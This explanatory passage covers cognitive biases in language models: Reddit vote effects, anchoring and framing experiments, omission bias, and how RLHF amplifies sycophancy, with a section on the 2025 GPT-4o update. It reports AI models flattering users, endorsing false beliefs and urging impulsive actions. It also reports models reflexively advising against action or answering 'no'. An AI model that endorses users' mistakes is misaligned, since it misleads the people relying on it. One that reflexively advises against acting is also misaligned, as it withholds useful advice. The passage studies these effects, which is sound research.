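Votes can also affect an AI system's answers without any training. Reddit Answers is a search tool that finds relevant threads when someone asks a question, selects comments from them and has a language model write a summary. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to it three times each, which produced 30,000 answers. They then compared the comments that the tool used with the rest of the 14.68 million comments in the threads it had found:

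| | Comments used | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median position by score within the thread | 91st percentile | 45th percentile for comments not used |
| Median time after the original post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours for comments not used |
| Direct replies to the post | 92% | 53% of all comments |
| Score of zero or below | 0.5% | 5.1% of all comments |

In a statistical model that compared comments within the same thread, score had the largest effect on selection. A comment ranked one standard deviation higher by score in its thread had 2.88 times the odds of selection, which would raise a 10% chance to about 24%. Direct replies to the post had about twice the odds of other comments. Earlier comments had higher odds even after adjusting for score, but the commenter's total karma made no clear difference.

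The tool also favoured formal comments over ones about personal experience. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments it quoted but only 0.06% of its own answers, so a reader may mistake one person's story for general advice.

These are associations, and some of the preference for high scores is sensible because good answers tend to earn votes. The study audits retrieval and summary, not training, so it shows that a system can pass on the advantages of prominent comments, but not that votes have changed what a language model learned. The result also may not extend to chatbots that search the whole web. When Goyal and colleagues made GPT-5 search before answering, only seven of its 2,065 citations were to Reddit.

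### How much reaches the trained model

For a loud-first effect to change a trained model's answers, four things have to be true:

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Early votes and prominent positions attract more votes or attention | Demonstrated in randomised experiments, though the size varies between sites |
| Votes help to decide what enters the training data | Documented for WebText, SHP and some quality classifiers |
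| The same kinds of answer benefit in many threads | Some support from observation |
| The trained model gives those answers more often | Inferred from how training works |

The third link is easy to overlook. Luck can decide which answer wins a thread, but if an answer for closing the city centre wins one discussion and an answer against it wins the next, a model that learns from thousands of discussions will average most of that luck out. An advantage that consistently goes to the same kind of answer will remain. For example, Ye and colleagues found that the quickest replies are worse but get more votes, although they studied forums on only one subject. Strong optimisation can enlarge such an advantage, as in the earlier example of strained raters. Luck matters more for obscure questions, which a model may have seen discussed only once or twice.

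Early votes and prominent voices probably affect language models less than the experiments on websites might suggest. A post that 500 websites have copied counts only once if a developer removes every duplicate, and a good quality filter discards many hasty replies. Many of the preference comparisons used to train a model such as Olmo 3 also come from machines, without any public vote.

Deduplication is often incomplete, however, and sometimes deliberately so. The team behind *DataComp-LM* searched for duplicates separately within each of 100 parts of its dataset. A later search of the whole dataset, with a different method, marked 85% of the remaining documents for removal. For *K2-V2* (2025), developers treated the number of copies as an indirect sign of quality and gave widely copied pages more weight:

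| Copies found | Weight in training |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

A page with 2,000 copies thus counts ten times as much as a page with one. It would count 2,000 times as much if every copy remained, and the same under full deduplication. Removing copies also doesn't remove posts in which one person repeats a point in different words, so the resident's 200 posts could all remain.

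An experiment modelled on Music Lab could measure how early votes affect a trained model. Researchers would post the same questions and answers in several separate forums. In half of the forums, they would give an early upvote to one side of each question, always the same side so that the advantage could not average out. They would then train a copy of the same model on each forum's highest-scoring answers and compare how often the copies took the favoured side. Another copy, trained on votes from people who saw the answers in random order and without scores, would show what people prefer when they vote independently. Repeating the training with and without deduplication and quality filters would show how much of the effect those steps remove.

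## Anchoring, framing and bias towards inaction

A vote count that readers see before they judge a comment can act as an anchor. Anchoring pulls a judgement towards a number or answer seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates.

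Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, or the anchor may make nearby numbers come to mind more easily. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) favours a third account, in which the anchor brings to mind facts that would fit it. Whatever the cause, an anchor that everyone sees produces a shared error, which averaging doesn't remove.

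### Anchors and sensible hints

The usual measure compares a group that saw a high anchor with a group that saw a low one:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as far as the anchor does. Suppose a wheel stops at 50 for one group and 200 for another before they guess the answer to the birthday puzzle. If their median guesses are 100 and 160, the guesses differ by 60 and the anchors by 150, so the index is 60/150, or 0.4.

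An index above zero isn't always a mistake, because some numbers are useful hints. Suppose a person's own estimate has a typical error of s, a hint has a typical error of t, and the two errors are independent and centred on zero. If the person puts a weight of w on the hint, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × s² + w² × t²

This is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + t²)

Changing the hint from low to high then moves the estimate by w times the difference, so a sensible person has an anchoring index of w, and only the part of an index above w is bias. The value of w is 0.5 when the hint is as reliable as the person's own estimate, approaches 1 when the person knows almost nothing, and is 0 when the hint comes from a wheel of fortune, whose number carries no information.

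Several other effects can look like anchoring. Changing one part of the prompt at a time separates them:

| Change to the birthday question | What a change in the answer would indicate |
|---|---|
| A wheel stops at 50 or at 200 | Anchoring on an irrelevant number |
| A textbook gives 50 or 200 | Use of a hint, which may be sensible |
| The user believes the answer is 50 or 200 | Agreement with the user, perhaps mixed with anchoring |
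| The options "23" and "183" swap places | An order effect |

Many experiments set the anchor with a question such as "Is it higher or lower than 200?" The effect is hard to classify as a bias, because people don't usually ask about wildly implausible numbers. A listener could reasonably take 200 as a hint unless the experimenter says it is random.

### Anchoring in earlier models

Anchoring appears even in small models with little or no tuning. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment for six open models, including GPT-2. Each model was given the number a roulette wheel had landed on, asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller, and then asked for a best guess. Valencia-Clavijo calculated each model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100%, and repeated the test with other questions and numbers in case the models had memorised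 the original. The average answer usually moved towards the anchor, though by very different amounts. GPT-2 had no training on ratings, so such training can't be necessary for the effect.

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from a forecasting game, repeating each question 30 times. Of 162 differences between answers given after high and low anchors, only 11 went in the opposite direction from the anchors. But many of the anchors were useful information. For example, the anchors for next week's Tesla share price were the previous week's lowest and highest prices. A forecaster should take those into account, so the study is stronger evidence that models use the numbers in a prompt than that they misuse them.

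Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested two kinds of anchor on 11 models. In 60 questions, a model first judged whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given number and then estimated it. Another 40 questions came with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. Most models answered each question 100 times with each anchor:

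| Model | Average index, higher-or-lower questions | Higher-or-lower questions with clear anchoring | Irrelevant-number questions with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6 on this index. The larger models scored lower, and irrelevant numbers affected them much less often than the higher-or-lower questions did. The figures probably overstate anchoring somewhat. Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index, so a shift away from the anchor raised the average as much as a shift towards it. For irrelevant numbers, they counted any sufficiently large and consistent change in the answer, in either direction.

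### Where anchoring vanishes

Current models can ignore a random number almost completely. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, took 50 factual questions and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. In one version of the prompt the number came from an unrelated random-number generator. In the other, the same number came from a "reliable reference source". The index here uses logarithms, so that both anchors are equally far from the truth:

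| Model | Index for a random number | 95% interval | Index for a "reliable" number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.92 to 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.20 to 2.24 | −0.37 |

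An anchor may have no effect on a model that can already answer the question correctly, and a preliminary check suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini could do this for many of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the check did not flag, is the most informative case. Its answers moved about halfway towards the "reliable" number, so it does revise them, but they hardly moved towards a random one. The results for the last two models are too noisy to support a conclusion.

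Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, examined how knowledge affects anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. It was between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, which the model could not have learned about, so its answers nearly repeated the anchor. People score about 0.49. Bose points out that both responses may have been sensible. The formula above gives the anchor a weight near 0 when s is very small and, provided the anchor carries some information, near 1 when s is very large. The experiment had no questions on which the model had partial information, where people's anchoring is easiest to recognise as a mistake.

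Confidence seems to matter more than accuracy in whether a model resists anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which confidently wrong models could resist anchors, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were right.

### Does thinking longer help?

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had some of the lowest bias scores in the tests by Huang and colleagues. But they were also much larger than most of the other models, so the reasoning may not be why they scored low.

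*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) separated the two by turning reasoning on and off in the same model. The study tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 questions about business decisions. The questions came from a benchmark of 30 biases built for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). In a typical anchoring question, a manager must decide what share of the testing equipment to use for a new procedure. One version asks only for the share, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

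All seven models moved towards the anchor, by an average of 16% of the range of answer options. Reasoning for longer did not reliably reduce the effect. Asking the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered it on all five anchoring questions, but only by an average of 1.5% of the range, which could be chance.

The test covered a fairly narrow range of reasoning lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens on average even at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. The test also included only five questions.

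These results look inconsistent with Jhang's near-zero figures, which may be because the anchors differ. Jhang's prompts make clear that the number is random. A question about allocating "more than 74%" doesn't, and it could suggest that 74% is a normal amount in that company. There is also no correct allocation to recall, just as there is no correct number of days on which to close a city centre. Kraishan treats the number as irrelevant, but a human adviser might reasonably take it into account. Kraishan also tested older models, so capability could explain part of the difference.

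### Framing

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts in different words. In the classic experiment, people choose between a programme that will certainly save some victims of a disease and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. They tend to choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The change in wording lowers the share who choose the certain option by about 50 percentage points.

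Bose gave gpt-oss-120B both versions and found a difference of only 2 points. When Bose added to the prompt that this was a study of framing, the difference rose to 62 points. It was 79 points in an invented scenario that the model could not have memorised, though Bose used just one scenario of each kind. The model seems to have learned what people do in such experiments and to reproduce it when cued. Researchers who name the bias in their prompts may therefore produce the effect they are looking for.

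In Kraishan's study, framing shifted the answers of all seven models in the opposite direction from the human pattern, with an average score of −0.34. A model that shifts this way is just as inconsistent as one that makes the human error, but a researcher who looks only for the human error could miss it. Kraishan suggests that tuning may have overcorrected a human-like bias, but did not test this.

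Framing effects can also disappear when models calculate the answer. Jhang gave four smaller models the success rates of two groups, or the equivalent failure rates, and asked for the overall chance of success. The models' answers differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points between the two wordings. When the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic first, the difference fell to zero. The business decisions in Kraishan's study cannot be settled by calculation, which may be why longer reasoning did not help there.

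### Anchoring among raters

A model that isn't prone to anchoring can still learn from people who were anchored when they rated its answers. Raters might be anchored by a suggested score already on the form, a label recommended by another model, or the first answer on the screen, which they then use to judge the second.

The nearest measurement comes from pathology, where *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared people's assessments of samples with and without a suggestion from an AI system. Their assessments moved moderately towards the suggestion, with a coefficient of about 0.5, and moved further under time pressure. This could be rational. If the system is as reliable as the person, the formula above also gives 0.5, and hurried people should rely on the system more because their own judgements are worse. But the suggestion is still a problem for anyone who wants independent judgements.

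Suppose raters would give one answer 60 points and another 40, and they move halfway towards any suggestion they see. These are the scores they would enter:

| Suggested scores | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| 80 for both | 70 | 60 |
| 50 for the better, 80 for the worse | 55 | 60 |

If the form suggests the same score for every answer, the better answer still scores higher, but by half as much. If the suggestions come from a model that ranks the two answers wrongly, the raters' scores rank them wrongly too. Hiring more raters would not help, because they would all see the same suggestions.

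Bias from the order of the answers is easier to correct. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, and appearing first adds 10 percentage points to either answer's share. A then gets 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, so randomising the order keeps the average at 60%. If A always comes first, the reward model learns an exaggerated lead.

These figures illustrate the mechanism, but it is hard to find published measurements of how much a suggested score or the order of answers sways the people who rate chatbots. Developers could collect this data cheaply by showing different raters the same pair of answers and varying the order or the suggested score.

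Replacing raters with models does not avoid the problem. Valencia-Clavijo cites studies in which model judges favoured answers in certain positions and earlier scores influenced later ones. A developer can at least have a model judge every pair twice, in both orders and without memory of the first judgement, which is harder with people.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to favour doing nothing over acting, even when acting would have better results. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When following a rule conflicted with a greater overall benefit, the models usually advised against acting, and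 did so more strongly than the human participants. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

Advice against acting may come from a habit of answering "no". Suppose the mayor asks a model two questions on separate occasions:

| Question | Model says yes | Model in effect recommends closing |
|---|---|---|
| Should the city close its centre to cars? | 20% | 20% |
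| Should the city leave its centre open to cars? | 40% | 60% |

The choice is the same in both rows, but the recommendation changes with the wording. Across the two questions, the model recommends closing 40% of the time on average. Its tendency to say "no" lowers that by 20 percentage points for the first question and raises it by 20 for the second. A researcher who asked only the first question would mistake much of this tendency for a preference for inaction. Grok's tendency to vote "no" in the Swiss referendums is ambiguous in the same way, because a "no" there usually leaves things as they are.

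In a second study, with 490 people in the preprint, Cheung and colleagues varied the wording. The models still preferred inaction, and all except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency people didn't have. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in the models when the researchers used more natural, everyday dilemmas.

Small details of presentation can distort such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings on the subject did not hold up. Testing both wordings, as Cheung and colleagues did, rules out one such artefact but not all.

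It is also unclear how far these results apply to current models. Jhang tested a related bias, the preference for an existing state of affairs, on 32 everyday decisions. The prompt labelled one of two options, chosen at random, as the current arrangement or the default, and the model estimated the chance that a given option was better. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the label changed the estimate by less than 1.5 percentage points on average, while advice from an independent person who had studied the case changed it by 50 to 72 points. But keeping an existing arrangement differs from refusing to act in a moral dilemma, so the study by Cheung and colleagues would need to be repeated to learn whether omission bias has faded too.

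### Do these biases come from the base model or from tuning?

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without tuning and traced both biases to chatbot tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of demonstrations, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases in the resulting 12 models.

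Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the human direction. These are the averages over three runs:

| Bias | OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 | OLMo tuned on Flan | T5 tuned on Tulu-2 | T5 tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Judging valid arguments by how believable they are | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
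| Preference for the status quo | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

In the first two rows, the results depend heavily on the base model and hardly at all on the demonstrations. Anchoring also appears to depend on the base model, but it varies a lot between runs. Three copies of T5 tuned on the same Tulu-2 data scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01. Preference for the status quo shows no clear pattern.

Itzhak and colleagues compared all 32 biases at once by measuring how well the models separate into groups. On a scale where 1 means compact, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.10, by demonstrations 0.03 and at random 0.01. The base model matters more than the demonstrations, but even the groups based on it overlap heavily. The ranking was the same for models that other developers had built on Llama 2 and Mistral.

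The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human text, because OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, and any of these could explain their different biases. The experiment also covers only tuning on demonstrations, so it can't rule out an effect of preference comparisons.

The two studies can both be right. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 showed almost no bias towards judging valid arguments by their believability, scoring 0.04 and −0.03. The versions tuned by their developers scored −0.32 and 0.50. Comparing the models before and after tuning suggests that tuning produced the bias, while swapping the demonstrations shows that its direction depends mostly on the base model. Tuning may bring out a tendency that the base model already has.

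The studies also concern different biases. The 32 that Itzhak and colleagues measured did not include omission bias or the tendency to say "no". The closest was preference for the status quo, which is the one with no clear pattern. So anchoring could come mainly from the base model, and a preference for inaction mainly from tuning.

Tuning could plausibly have this effect. If a user might get hurt by following a chatbot's advice, raters may prefer the more cautious answer, and the company may instruct them to in its guidelines. A mild preference would be enough, because strong optimisation can turn a 60–40 split among raters into near-certainty. The model would then have a stronger omission bias than the people who trained it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by changing the raters' preferences and retraining the model.

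### Did models inherit these biases from people?

Many researchers infer that models inherited their biases from people, because people wrote the training text. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* makes this argument about human-influenced sources such as websites. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) attribute this inheritance to models' tendency to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data.

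The mechanism is real, but a shared bias is weak evidence for it, because several other causes could produce the same result:

- **Sensible use of information.** A number in a prompt is usually there for a reason, so a model that knows little about the subject should move towards it.
- **Repetition.** In ordinary documents, a number that appears once tends to appear again, or is followed by similar numbers. A model could learn this accurate rule and apply it wrongly to a roulette wheel, without having read a single anchored judgement.
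- **Recall of famous experiments.** The training text includes many descriptions of what people do in psychology studies, and a model may act them out.
- **Tuning.** Raters, guidelines or demonstrations may create a tendency that ordinary writers don't have.
- **The test itself.** The labels or order of the options may decide the answer.

Some of the evidence fits poorly with simple inheritance. If models had absorbed human biases wholesale, the biases should appear together and in the human direction, but only one of the six biases in Kraishan's study clearly appeared in the human direction. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B showed no sign of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what has already been spent on it, although the effect is well known and strong in people. Models also can't have copied their tendency to answer "no" from a matching human bias,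 because people don't share it.

Inheritance alone does not explain a bias that is stronger in models than in people. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study in which models' biases were often larger than those of practising doctors. A model can inherit a common human error and also amplify it, because a low temperature or strong optimisation can make the error more frequent in the model than among the writers it learned from.

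Changing the training text would separate these explanations. Researchers could write documents about an invented world in which people see a random number and then estimate some quantity. In one version the estimates would ignore the number, in another they would move halfway towards it, and in a third they would move away from it. The rest of the text would be the same, with no descriptions of anchoring experiments. The researchers would train a copy of the same model from scratch on each version, then test all the copies on subjects that the invented documents never mention:

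| Main cause of anchoring | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Inheritance from writers | The copies differ, in line with the estimates they read |
| Repetition of numbers | All the copies move towards the anchor by about the same amount |
| Recall of famous experiments | No copy shows anchoring until the researchers add descriptions of them |
| Tuning | No copy shows anchoring until after tuning |

The new subjects are essential, because any model that learned its text well would reproduce the estimates within the invented world. Even a clear difference between the copies would prove only that models can inherit anchoring. To find out whether models trained on real text did inherit it, researchers would have to train one model on real text with the anchored judgements removed and another on the same text with an equal amount removed at random, then compare the two. Anchored judgements would be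 hard to find, because a reader can rarely tell which number influenced a writer.

Itzhak and colleagues describe training the same model on different text as costly and unrealistic, which is true of large models. But a university can afford to train GPT-2 several times, and Valencia-Clavijo found anchoring in models that small.

Researchers could study omission bias and the tendency to say "no" with a cheaper experiment at the tuning stage. They could tune copies of one open base model on different sets of preference comparisons about dilemmas. The cautious answer would win 60% of the time in one set, 50% in another and 40% in a third, with "yes" and "no" winning equally often in each. Comparing the copies would show whether raters' caution causes omission bias. To test the tendency to say "no" separately, researchers could vary how often "no" wins while keeping the cautious answer winning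 50% of the time.

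## Motivated reasoning and the reward for agreement

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence or answers by whether they support what one wants or already believes. It could affect a chatbot in several ways. Suppose a user writes that the answer to the birthday puzzle is 183 and asks a chatbot to confirm it:

- A rater who also believes 183 may prefer an answer that confirms it, because it matches the rater's own belief.
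- A rater who knows that the answer is 23 may still prefer the confirmation, because it is kinder to the user.
- The model may itself reason towards the answer the user wants, for example by accepting a weak step because it leads to 183.

Either rater could teach a model sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unsound. But a sycophantic model need not engage in motivated reasoning, since it could work out that the answer is 23 and confirm 183 anyway.

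### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 preference comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of these features, and it correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and the effect of matching beliefs was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

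A preference for agreement is not necessarily a fault, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They used a language model to grade answers in three datasets of human choices, after checking that its verdicts matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points:

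| User's claim | Anthropic's early data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, raters rewarded agreement mostly where it was appropriate. Chatbot Arena's users rewarded it most when someone made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, while the raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred to see such claims corrected. These results make it hard to argue that people in general want flattery. Still, if most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and a reward model trained on their ratings may also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

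Neither study can distinguish raters who favour their own beliefs from raters who want to please the user. Preference datasets rarely record what the rater believes, and on Chatbot Arena the rater and the user are the same person.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. They asked five crowdworkers to choose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected and explained it. The workers were not the users who held the belief, and they could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Motivated reasoning need not explain this, because the researchers had picked the most convincing endorsement from 4,096 attempts, and a worker who chose it may have found it persuasive.

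### How tuning amplifies a preference for agreement

A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Take one prompt that contains a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let w = exp(β × r) be the factor by which tuning multiplies an answer's probability before everything is scaled to add up to one. Writing E for an average over the starting model's answers, the tuned model's rate of agreement is E(A × w) / E(w). Subtracting the starting rate, E(A), gives

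change in agreement = (E(A × w) − E(A) × E(w)) / E(w)

The top line is the covariance of A and w, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger factors. Tuning therefore increases sycophancy exactly when this covariance is positive. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average factors of agreeing and correcting answers, the formula becomes

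change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / E(w)

Suppose raters choose agreement 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. If every correcting answer scores 0 and every agreeing answer 0.5, then at β = 1 the factors are 1 and 1.65. For a starting model that agrees 30% of the time, E(w) is 1.19, and the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 11 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the starting model:

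| Starting model agrees | After tuning, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 41% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% of the time | 1.6% | 11% | 60% |

A model that already gives the correct answer nearly every time has little agreement to amplify. The formula includes p × (1 − p) for this reason. This term is 0.21 for the model in the first row and about 0.01 for the model in the second.

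Strong optimisation can also turn a fall in agreement into a rise. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. Corrections score higher on average, and at β = 1 the rate of agreement falls from 30% to 21%. At β = 5 it rises to 86%, because the few charming answers now outweigh all the others. A developer who tests a reward model only on typical answers could miss this reversal.

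### From raters' choices to the score gap

When β is small, w is roughly 1 + β × r, so only the average scores matter, and agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the raters through what they call mixed pairs, each made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, their measure of bias is

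B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log of these odds is the difference between the two scores. If the model fits the raters' choices exactly, B is therefore the average score gap, and a positive B means weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

The effect of tuning on sycophancy depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine mixed pairs, and prefer an excellent correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. B is then (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so mild tuning makes the model slightly less sycophantic even though raters favor agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

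Real choices rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement still scores higher on average if B is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if the actual and predicted shares on mixed pairs all lie between 20% and 80%, and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average, any B above 0.31 is enough. The gap of 0.5 in the earlier example is therefore large enough under these conditions.

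### Why opposite sides do not cancel

One might hope that a varied group of raters would balance out. Suppose half of all users believe that closing the city centre never costs shops any trade, and half believe that it always ruins them. Both claims are overstated. The raters hold the same two beliefs in equal numbers, and each picks the answer they are biased towards 62% of the time:

| What raters favour, and who rates | Agreement wins when the user says "never" | Agreement wins when the user says "always" |
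|---|---|---|
| Their own belief, with prompts assigned at random | 50% | 50% |
| Their own belief, with each person rating replies to their own prompts | 62% | 62% |
| Whatever pleases the user, with any assignment | 62% | 62% |

The raters' biases cancel in the first row but not in the other two, because raters on both sides reward agreement with whoever is asking. The reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it can learn to favour "never" for one user and "always" for another. A developer who checks the whole dataset for a slant would find none, because each claim wins equally often. The shared error favours the user's view, whichever side that is, so collecting more ratings from both sides does not remove it.

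### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and several public reward models scored them all. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsements scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

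The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β. Increasing N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the other prompts.

This result is partly expected, since choosing answers by score produces more of whatever scores highly. However, the researchers had measured the score gaps on a different model's answers, so the result also shows that the gaps carry over between models. They also found more sycophancy in a fully tuned model than in the version before reinforcement learning. Their tests start from finished reward models, so they do not establish that human raters caused the gaps.

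Older results fit a theory in which optimising against a reward model can either increase or reduce a language model's agreement with users. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The model repeated users' mistakes less often with best-of-N sampling, but more often during reinforcement learning.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public case of sycophancy in a released model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

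The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how little it might take. Suppose the main reward favours correcting the user by 0.5 points, and thumbs ratings favour agreement by 1 point:

| Weight of main reward | Weight of thumbs ratings | Combined gap in favour of agreement | Agreement after tuning from 30%, β = 5 |
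|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.2 | 14% |
| 60% | 40% | +0.1 | 41% |

OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so thumbs ratings may not be the only cause.

Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update largely because a small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it, judging partly by their thumbs ratings. If users' approval had pushed the model towards flattery, further approval from users couldn't reveal the problem.

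### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Most discussions of sycophancy blame the preference stage, but few researchers have tested earlier ones. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, including Olmo 3. These are the averages over the three:

| Behaviour | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference tuning | Final model |
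|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Takes the user's side on a matter of opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts the user's premises | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Nearly all the sycophancy was there before preference tuning. Tuning raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The average change across all nine was close to zero.

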